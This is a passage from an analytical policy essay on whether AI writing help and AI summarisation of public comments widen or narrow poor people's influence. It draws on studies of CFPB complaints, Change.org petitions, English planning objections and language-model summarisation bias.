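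Surveys of the whole population show that richer people use AI more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 41 per cent of those with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 49 per cent with middle incomes and 66 per cent with upper incomes. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey reported in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, someone had recently used AI in 40.2 per cent of households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7 per cent of those with $150,000 or more, though richer households often have more members who might use it.

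The gap also varies between products. In spring 2026 the research group Epoch AI surveyed people about the AI services they had used in the past week. People with household incomes under $50,000 are 24 per cent of American adults. They made up 17 per cent of ChatGPT's users, 6 per cent of Claude's and 32 per cent of Meta AI's.

These surveys and the complaint data can both be accurate, because Liang and colleagues studied only people who complained. Among them, those who find formal English hard have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help. But some of the AI text may come from credit-repair firms, which charge customers to dispute negative entries on their credit reports. If these firms find more customers in less educated areas, the complaint data are weak evidence of how much residents use AI themselves.

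### Whether complaints written with AI succeed more often

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, examined 1,134,512 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. They used a commercial detector to identify complaints very probably written by AI and others very probably written by people alone. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3 per cent of the likely-AI cases and 39.9 per cent of the likely-human ones.

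That gap of 9.4 percentage points does not show that AI helped. People who use chatbots might, for example, keep better records or complain more often about problems that companies readily fix. To account for such differences, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether people get relief only by affecting whether they use AI.

Suppose two towns each send 1,000 complaints and differ only in their internet access. In the better-connected town, 200 people use AI and 407 get relief. In the other, 100 use AI and 400 get relief. If internet access can affect relief only through AI, the 100 extra users account for the seven extra successes, so using AI raises a person's chance of relief by seven percentage points.

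Shin and colleagues used two such variables, the share of households in a zip code with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Complaints were more likely to be AI-written in zip codes where either share was higher. After adjusting for each complaint's date and content and for local income and education, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

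The method assumes that internet access and language affect relief only through AI use. This would be wrong if companies treated complaints from immigrant neighbourhoods differently, or if credit-repair firms were concentrated there and filed the kinds of complaint that companies tend to settle. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release and found no sign that either variable predicted relief. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out a connection that began later, for example because credit-repair firms expanded in those neighbourhoods.

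The two variables also have only a small effect on AI use. Suppose AI writes 10 per cent of complaints in a zip code where a tenth of residents speak another language at home. By the study's estimates, it would write about 11.4 per cent in a similar zip code where six tenths do. If AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 points, the relief rate in the second zip code would be about 0.1 points higher, and the check on older complaints could have missed a direct effect several times that size. The narrow confidence interval therefore probably comes more from the direct comparison of AI and human complaints, with its many adjustments, than from the instrumental variables.

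Detectors can also mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI writing. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, found that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by such writers. This is probably a minor problem for Shin and colleagues, because their detector flagged hardly any complaints from before ChatGPT.

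### The same facts in better prose

Three experiments provide firmer evidence that wording matters. For the first two, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each of 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a company, read five complaints, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. The third experiment used 50 other complaints and kept the rewrites about as long as the originals.

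| Experiment | Participants | Average gain from AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 0.31 points |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | 0.32 points |
| 3 (equal length) | 406 people who had worked in finance | 0.17 points |

In a pilot study, complaints that had won money from real companies scored about half a point higher than complaints that had not. AI editing raised scores by more than half of that difference in the first two experiments and by about a third of it in the third. Part of the gain in the first two may have come from length.

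The participants were not spending a company's money and could not look up the customer's account. But both versions contained the same facts, so these results support the equalising view's claim that clumsy writing puts people with good cases at a disadvantage.

Shin and colleagues also found that people who used AI would have been less likely than others to win without it, for reasons their data did not capture. They concluded that AI can act as an "equalizer". That may be right, but the unmeasured reasons may not include poverty. The study had no data on individual incomes, and some of these people may have had weaker cases. It also shows that people with worse prospects used AI more, not that AI helped them more than it helped others.

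It also does not show whether AI led people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have. For a poor person who used to give up halfway through the form, being able to finish it could matter more than a gain of 6.9 points.

### When companies stopped giving relief

Those complaints end in March 2024, and the number filed has risen sharply since. The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), and 88 per cent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting. Nobody has established how much AI contributed to the increase, but copying was common. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, found that 59.3 per cent of the complaint texts published in 2025 matched another one word for word.

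Meanwhile, two of the three big credit bureaus began resolving a much smaller share of complaints in the customer's favour. ProPublica found that Experian's share fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2024 to less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's had roughly halved by October 2025. The bureaus blamed illegitimate complaints, especially from credit-repair firms, and a CFPB spokesperson said that bots and these firms had flooded the system.

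But Equifax, the third bureau, faced a similar surge and mostly kept up its rate of relief. In January 2025 it had signed a binding agreement with the CFPB to improve how it handled disputes. The Trump administration then took over the CFPB, froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. The contrast suggests that pressure from a regulator affects people's chances of relief more than the quality of their writing does, though three companies are too few to prove it.

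Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had no obvious need for help with writing. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and she had a letter from the loan's manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. She disputed the debt repeatedly, including through the CFPB, but none of the three credit bureaus removed it. TransUnion answered her last dispute with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her.

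The CFPB has also made complaining harder. People now have to click through warnings, vouch for the truth of their complaint and provide personal details to prove they are real, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) reports that the CFPB is considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who did not first use the companies' own dispute process. These steps may stop some abuse. But a chatbot's help with writing a complaint is less useful if the rest of the process gets more complicated, and people with little time or confidence are the most likely to drop out.

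### If everybody's writing improves

Even a company that wants to treat customers fairly might respond differently once every complaint is well written. If it gives a refund whenever a complaint shows that the customer is owed one, everyone with a good case can gain from clearer writing. If it instead refunds the 40 most convincing complainants out of every 100, it will still give only 40 refunds when all 100 use AI. Under this rule, AI might help a bad writer catch up with the others, but someone who couldn't use it would fall behind.

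The experiments by Shin and colleagues cannot show which is closer to the truth, because participants judged a mix of edited and unedited complaints. An edited complaint may have done well partly because the one before it was hard to follow.

In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafted petitions from a short description. Users in Australia got it ten weeks later, and the delay makes it possible to test what happens when a large share of writers get AI help at once. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared how petitions changed in Australia and in the other three countries. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool used it.

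The typical petition grew by about 55 words, from 110, and petitions became more alike. In a separate test, readers rated petitions written with access to the tool as better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to Australia (confidence interval 1.6 to 7.7). The share that attracted a comment within a month did not clearly change.

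The AI writing tool did not attract more petitioners. It also did not appear to help people whose first petition had received no comments, since those who had the tool for their second petition did no better than those who didn't. Good writing predicted success before the tool was introduced, but afterwards the link weakened or even reversed, much as it did for job applications on Freelancer.com.

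Corpus and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lack local detail, that readers may distrust them, or that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they barely wrote. The last explanation is plausible because most signatures probably come from people who heard about a petition from friends, the news or social media. Using a chatbot to improve the text does not give someone with few contacts more people to share it with.

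The study examined an early tool, and newer ones write better. It also measured signatures, which readers can choose whether to give, whereas a company has to respond to a complaint.

### From complaints to policy

Complaints to companies are the easiest case for AI to help with, because the customer knows what went wrong, the company can check the facts, and a refund for one customer rarely means another goes without. But the company decides whether to give the refund, so it counts as political influence only if an official's decision brought it about.

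Policy claims compete. An agency can't both tighten and loosen the same pollution limit, so it still has to choose between residents and factory owners even if AI helps both make their cases equally well. Some individual requests compete too. If a council has the money to treat 40 damp homes this year, a better letter from one tenant may only move another tenant down the list.

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) report a survey experiment in which participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. At every level of education, those who used AI found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher. But they did not rate their own understanding of the policy any higher, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

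AI improved less educated people's comments no more than other people's, so it did not narrow the gap in quality. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement could still matter more to less educated people if it lifts their comments to the level officials take seriously. Suppose officials seriously consider any comment that scores at least 6 out of 10, and AI adds two points to every comment. A less educated person's comment might rise from 4.5 to 6.5 and pass, while a graduate's comment that scored 7 would have passed without AI. But if officials consider only the best 50 comments, adding two points to every comment leaves the same 50 at the top.

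The lack of any gain in understanding from AI writing help is a bigger problem for comments on regulations than for complaints. A customer can know that a fee was wrong without understanding banking law, but a commenter who can't tell which part of a rule to object to may only send the agency a comment that is easier to read and still gives it no reason to act.

A chatbot can suggest what to ask for as well as how to say it, but its suggestions may not reflect poor people's interests. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million public comments to the rules they addressed, includes a test in which language models suggest how a proposed rule should change. Their suggestions mostly matched points that government bodies and industry had made in real comments, and rarely those from unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not change this.

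A tenant who tells a chatbot exactly what happened and what should change would probably get a comment that better reflects their views. But people who don't understand the proposal are the most likely to leave the argument to the chatbot. They could send the agency a well-written comment that repeats a point industry has already made.

### AI objections to new homes in England

Better-off people can use the same tools to protect what they have. In England, residents can object to a planning application, and councils are supposed to weigh objections on planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, rather than count them. A resident who knows which grounds are valid therefore has an advantage. Until recently, a credible objection usually meant hiring a consultant, at a cost that could run into thousands of pounds, according to Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*

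The website Objector AI now does much of this for £45. According to Pinsent Masons, it analyses an application, ranks the possible objections and writes letters, reports and speeches, with a bespoke service for larger developments. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter. Objector AI's co-founder Hannah George says in The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford consultants.

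AI writing help probably gets a better hearing for people who can spare £45 for an AI service but not several thousand pounds for a consultant. The richest objectors could already pay a consultant, and many of the poorest would find even £45 hard to justify, though they can use a free chatbot instead. Nobody has published the incomes of the people who use these services.

Making it easier to object to new housing may hurt poor people even if the objectors are not rich. Homeowners beside a proposed development know that it could affect their view or the value of their house, so they have a reason to write to the council. AI makes writing easier for a family in overcrowded housing too, but the family usually doesn't know about the application, even though it might one day rent one of the new flats.

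Tenants whose estate a developer wants to demolish have much more to lose than a view, and they could also use the tools to find planning grounds for an objection that they would never have found alone. They would still need to check the result, because planners warn that AI-written objections can contain invented case law. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* tell AI systems to rely only on verifiable sources, but a tenant without a lawyer may have no easy way to know whether a chatbot has followed them.

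## How officials sort messages, and who is lost when software does it

An official still has to decide how much time to give a tenant's letter, however well a chatbot helped write it. Since long before AI, offices have done this by grouping similar messages, checking who sent them, reading some kinds first, or reading only a sample. Software now does much of this work, and some officials may read its summaries instead of the messages.

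### Grouping similar messages

Grouping can save a lot of time. For *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) collected 9,438 comments on two US environmental rules and set aside 6,923 (73 per cent) as near-copies of others. An official who did the same would have about 2,500 left to read.

A person who signs a form letter loses little when software groups similar letters, if the letter contains everything they wanted to say and the office counts the copies. Someone who adds a sentence of their own can lose more. Suppose a food bank supplies a 400-word letter, and one member adds, "I lost my food stamps because my employer cut my hours in March." The addition makes up about 3 per cent of her letter, so software that groups letters that share at least 95 per cent of their wording would treat hers as another copy. If staff then read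 only one letter from the group, they will probably miss her sentence, which contains the only new information for the agency.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a report on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments and issued recommendations in 2021. It encouraged agencies to use software to find duplicates and suggested they could publish one example from a set of identical comments, or only the parts that differ. Staff who saw those parts would see the food bank member's sentence.

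That advice came out before campaigns could easily have a chatbot write a different letter for each supporter. In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants for a new project on processing public comments, which it expects to lead to a formal recommendation, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October, it requested public comment in a notice listed in PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky*.

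### Checking senders and choosing what to read first

An MP's office has a good reason to ask for a constituency address, because MPs represent particular places. But someone sleeping on friends' sofas may not have one. A stricter check, such as asking for photo identification, would also turn away people without documents and put off people who fear that a complaint could get back to their landlord or the benefits office.

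In an invented example, 900 better-off people and 100 poor people want to write to an agency. If an identity check stops 5 per cent of the better-off and 20 per cent of the poor, the agency receives 855 messages from the better-off and 80 from the poor, and poor people's share falls from 10 to 8.6 per cent. The check could still be worth having if it keeps out thousands of forgeries. ACUS's 2021 advice included a lighter measure, letting people ask the agency to remove or anonymise comments that somebody else sent in their names. That puts no burden on genuine senders, but it works only if the people named find out.

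Reading urgent casework first probably helps poor people, as described earlier, but reading expert submissions first probably doesn't, unless the office defines expertise broadly. *DOCKET* estimates that about 30 per cent of commenters on US regulations bring specialised knowledge. A cleaner who points out that the air monitor stands upwind of the power station may be as useful to a regulator as a consultant with a 60-page report. But a tired official, or software that looks for citations and technical terms, could easily give her comment low priority.

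### Reading a random sample

A random sample keeps each group's share of the messages about the same. If poor people send 1,500 of 10,000 messages, a random sample of 500 will include about 75 of theirs. But it still leaves out people who never wrote, and it is likely to miss rare information. Suppose three of the 10,000 messages report that an online benefits form rejects anyone with weekly wages. The sample has only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

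Officials can improve those odds by grouping messages by subject and reading some from every group, but what they read will no longer reflect how many people wrote about each subject. American agencies making regulations cannot rely on a sample alone, because they must respond to a serious objection even if only one person raised it.

### Where offices use AI

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET*. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes two of them, and Kim and colleagues describe several more. Legislatures seem to use AI more for casework, as in the House of Representatives pilot mentioned earlier.

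| Office | What the software does |
|---|---|
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Judges whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule |
| US Department of Transportation | Sorts comments into categories and detects their sentiment |
| US Department of Justice | Finds duplicates and computer-generated comments, groups comments by topic and picks out substantive arguments |
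| US Department of Energy | Extracts points from comments on environmental reviews |
| Canada's innovation ministry | Classified answers to a consultation on AI strategy, with staff reviewing the results |
| 14 offices in the US House | Sorts casework by agency and type of problem |

Using AI to summarize letters is riskier for senders than using it to search them. Erickson (2026), in slides for a scientific committee on the Chesapeake Bay, quotes an interviewee who uses AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find the right passage, but does not let it read letters and report what they say. An official who goes on to read the letters can still come across one that the index missed, while an official who reads only a summary won't know that anything is missing.

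### One comment under two job titles

Kim and colleagues tested whether summaries depend on who seems to have written a comment. They took 182 real comments, 102 on the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and 80 on the EPA's plan to repeal limits on greenhouse gases, and removed any sign of who wrote them. They then made 32 versions of each comment by adding an opening sentence and a signature. The versions used 16 names, chosen to suggest different races and sexes, and each name appeared once as a financial analyst and once as a street vendor.

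Eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised all of them, plus a version with no name or job and versions with added spelling and grammar mistakes. They wrote more than 106,000 summaries in total. To estimate how much meaning each summary kept, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then scores how similar the summary's list is to the original's. A score of 1 would mean that the two texts match.

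The commenter's name made no consistent difference to the summaries, but the commenter's job did. All eight models produced summaries that were less similar to the original when the comment came from a "street vendor".

| Measure | Street vendor compared with financial analyst | All summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original comment | 0.010 lower | Average 0.77, standard deviation 0.12 |
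| Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.03 more positive | Average −0.25, standard deviation 0.96 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 0.7 lower | Average 18.3 |
| Length, as a share of the original | 0.3 percentage points lower | Average 55% |

An official would not notice differences this small in a single summary. For a 300-word comment, the difference in length is about one word. The reading level falls slightly but still suits a postgraduate. The drop in similarity is about a twelfth of a standard deviation. Comments that scored one point higher for writing quality on a five-point scale had summaries that were 0.094 more similar to the original, which is nine times the size of that drop.

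Kim and colleagues suggest that small effects could add up over thousands of comments. That depends on how the effect is spread across the summaries. If every street vendor's summary is very slightly vaguer, an official who reads 5,000 of them may still learn every argument. But the average could be the same if one summary in 70 lost nearly everything, and then the official would miss almost all of what about 70 of the 5,000 vendors said.

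The paper gives one example of such a loss. A Google model summarised a text in detail when it had no name attached, but when the same text was attributed to "Mary Miller, a street vendor", the model wrote that she had provided "no further substantive feedback". The text was a page from the Federal Register, the government's journal, which somebody had submitted as a comment, so the model may reasonably have treated it as something other than Miller's opinion. In a more typical example, the summaries differed only in minor phrasing.

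The scores may also partly reflect the job titles. Models often repeated the title in the summary, and the researchers do not seem to have removed it before scoring. "Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor", and the formula for reading level counts syllables. In a 50-word summary that mentions the job once, those three syllables are enough to produce the whole 0.7-grade difference. A mention of street vending could also make a summary of a comment on power stations look less like the original, even if it kept every argument. If badly written comments tended to be short and have short summaries, the title would make up more of the text, which might explain why the gap was larger for them.

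So the experiment shows that a job title changes summaries, but it is weak evidence that models leave out more of what poor people say. The models tested are also old now, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Agencies' own tools may behave differently from the models tested.

The results on mistakes are more reassuring for people who write without help. The researchers added about two errors per 100 words, roughly half the rate they cite for native English speakers, to the 94 less well-written comments, and the summaries hardly changed. The quality of the argument and how clearly the writer organised it mattered much more. If software reads the mail, a tenant gains little from having a chatbot correct the spelling but might gain from help putting the facts in order.

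### Decisions that depend on phrasing

Software that decides what to do about a complaint could do more harm than software that summarises it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite 1,000 real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles and told them to keep every fact. The styles were meant to sound like people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

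Complaints in a more educated or higher-class style won money slightly more often, but the gaps were all within half a percentage point. Arbitrary differences were more common, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the system. Some of those differences may be legitimate, because two other AI models judged that some rewrites had changed a fact that mattered (3.3 per cent according to one model and 11.7 per cent according to the other). But the decisions also varied among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

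Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This removed 94 per cent of one system's education gap and 87 per cent of its class gap. But it reversed two gaps in another system, and individual decisions remained just as unstable. If such a system turned down a poor person, the reason would probably be unlucky phrasing rather than class bias. They would still need a human to appeal to, and people with little time or confidence are less likely to appeal.

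### Whether summaries drop unusual views

A summary of thousands of messages has to leave most of them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize the written opinions of 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 sets of ratings from people who had first written down their own opinions, then tested it on another 900. The summaries tended to under-represent views that few people held. The small model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.48), which is enough to reveal a general pattern but not to judge how well a summary represents one person.

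Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, studied the Canadian government's consultation on its AI strategy, which more than 11,000 people answered. For about 2,500 responses on education and 2,750 on trust in AI, Mahajan measured how close each came in meaning to the nearest sentence of the official six-sentence summary on that subject. Average scores were 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Six responses picked at random and used in place of the summary would have scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.58.

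That comparison is a little unfair to the official summaries, since members of the public probably write more like each other than like a ministry. Mahajan's finding that the summaries "effectively excluded" about 16 per cent of participants is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because he counted anyone more than one standard deviation below the average as excluded. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of people fall below that line however good the summary is.

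Who fell below the line is more worrying. On education, 79 per cent of those who criticised how schools use technology fell below it, but none of those who wrote about skills for work did. On trust, 88 per cent of a group who distrusted both the technology and its oversight fell below it. The software may not have caused this, because staff reviewed the results and the ministry may have wanted practical suggestions rather than objections. Mahajan did not compare the summaries with one that people wrote unaided.

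Neither study measured income, and a minority view is not necessarily a poor person's view. Poor people are most at risk of being left out when few of them write and nobody else asks for what they want. If 50 of 5,000 responses come from people who can't afford a home internet connection, they make up 1 per cent, and a six-sentence summary has little room for them. If they want the same thing as most other people, the summary may represent them well without mentioning them.

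### If software could read everything

A supporter of the equalising view can reply that officials had to ration attention because people did the reading, and that software is making this rationing unnecessary. In *DOCKET*, language models extracted 13.6 million separate claims from public comments and matched them to the parts of the rules they concerned. An agency with similar software could find the three messages about weekly wages that a random sample of the 10,000 would probably miss.

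This helps people with unusual problems, although software does not yet read everything. Only about 71 per cent of the comments in *DOCKET* were usable after processing, because some records were inaccessible and the software could not read some of the files. For one agency the figure was 43 per cent. Handwritten letters, including those photographed with a cheap phone, may be more likely to be unreadable to the software.

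Even if software read every message perfectly, officials would still have limited hours to read what it gives them, so poor people's share of that material would matter just as their share of the mail did. An office can also understand a request completely and still refuse it. In *DOCKET*, agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with another 11 per cent, and disagreed with 35 per cent.

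Whether better reading helps also depends on what the official is short of. If 60 tenants in one block complain about mould, software might trace all the complaints to one leaking roof, which costs less to mend than 60 bedrooms. If 300 homes need separate repairs and the council can afford 40, then 260 households will wait however carefully their letters are read. Software could still change which 40 come first, for example by ranking homes by how bad the damp is instead of how often the tenant has chased the council. That would help a tenant who could manage only one complaint. Software can change less when the decision is a vote in parliament, because an MP with a perfect summary of 2,000 emails still has only one vote and has to disappoint one side.

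The law may also make agencies more careful with some messages than with others. American agencies have to give reasons for their rules, but Lee quotes Hans van Oostrom, director of an AI centre at the University of Florida, as saying that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. If software overlooks a trade association's objection, the association's lawyers may notice and sue, whereas a street vendor whose comment is overlooked is unlikely to find out. An agency that worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has more reason to check how the software handles comments from organisations that can afford to sue.

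### Asking people instead of waiting for them to write

Officials can also seek out views instead of relying on whoever happens to write. An essay in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Conference of the United States* series argues that other forms of outreach can produce useful feedback and reduce pressure on the comment process. The essay and the Conference both focus mainly on regulations, but the idea could also apply to councils and parliaments.

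Surveys are the cheapest way to hear from people who would never write. They can include a question about income, which petition sites and comment forms lack, so officials can see what poor respondents want separately from everyone else. Poor people may be harder to reach, though. Giving extra weight to those who answer makes up for their small number, but not for any differences between them and those who don't answer. Surveys also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, and they put little pressure on politicians to act. The polls that Gilens collected had already recorded what poor Americans wanted, yet policy seldom followed.

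A citizens' panel brings together a small group, chosen partly at random, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Six House of Commons committees set up Climate Assembly UK, which invited people at 30,000 addresses in late 2019. Organisers sent extra letters to deprived areas because they expected fewer replies there. Only about 6 per cent of the invitations produced a volunteer. The organisers chose 110 of the volunteers to match the population on several characteristics, including education, and paid them for each weekend.

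Selection of this kind can set the panel's make-up by education or area, but the poor people on it are still those willing and able to give up several weekends. A 110-member panel that matched the country would have about 22 people from the poorest fifth. They would hear the same evidence as everyone else and have time to question experts, which helps address the lack of understanding that limits many comments on regulations. But a government can ignore a panel's recommendations as easily as it can ignore a petition.

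Active outreach has the most direct evidence on who takes part. In the Ugandan experiments, personal invitations drew far more people, and poorer people, than radio advertisements did. ACUS has also taken an interest in outreach, describing a forum where officials, community advocates and scholars discussed how underserved communities could take part in making regulations (ACUS, 2024).

An official who visits a food bank can explain which clause of a proposed rule affects the people there and ask what it would do to them, so people don't have to find the clause themselves. But visits take far more staff time per person than opening emails, and officials may keep returning to organisations they already know. If officials chose some of the places they visit at random from a list of deprived areas, they would also meet people no organisation represents.
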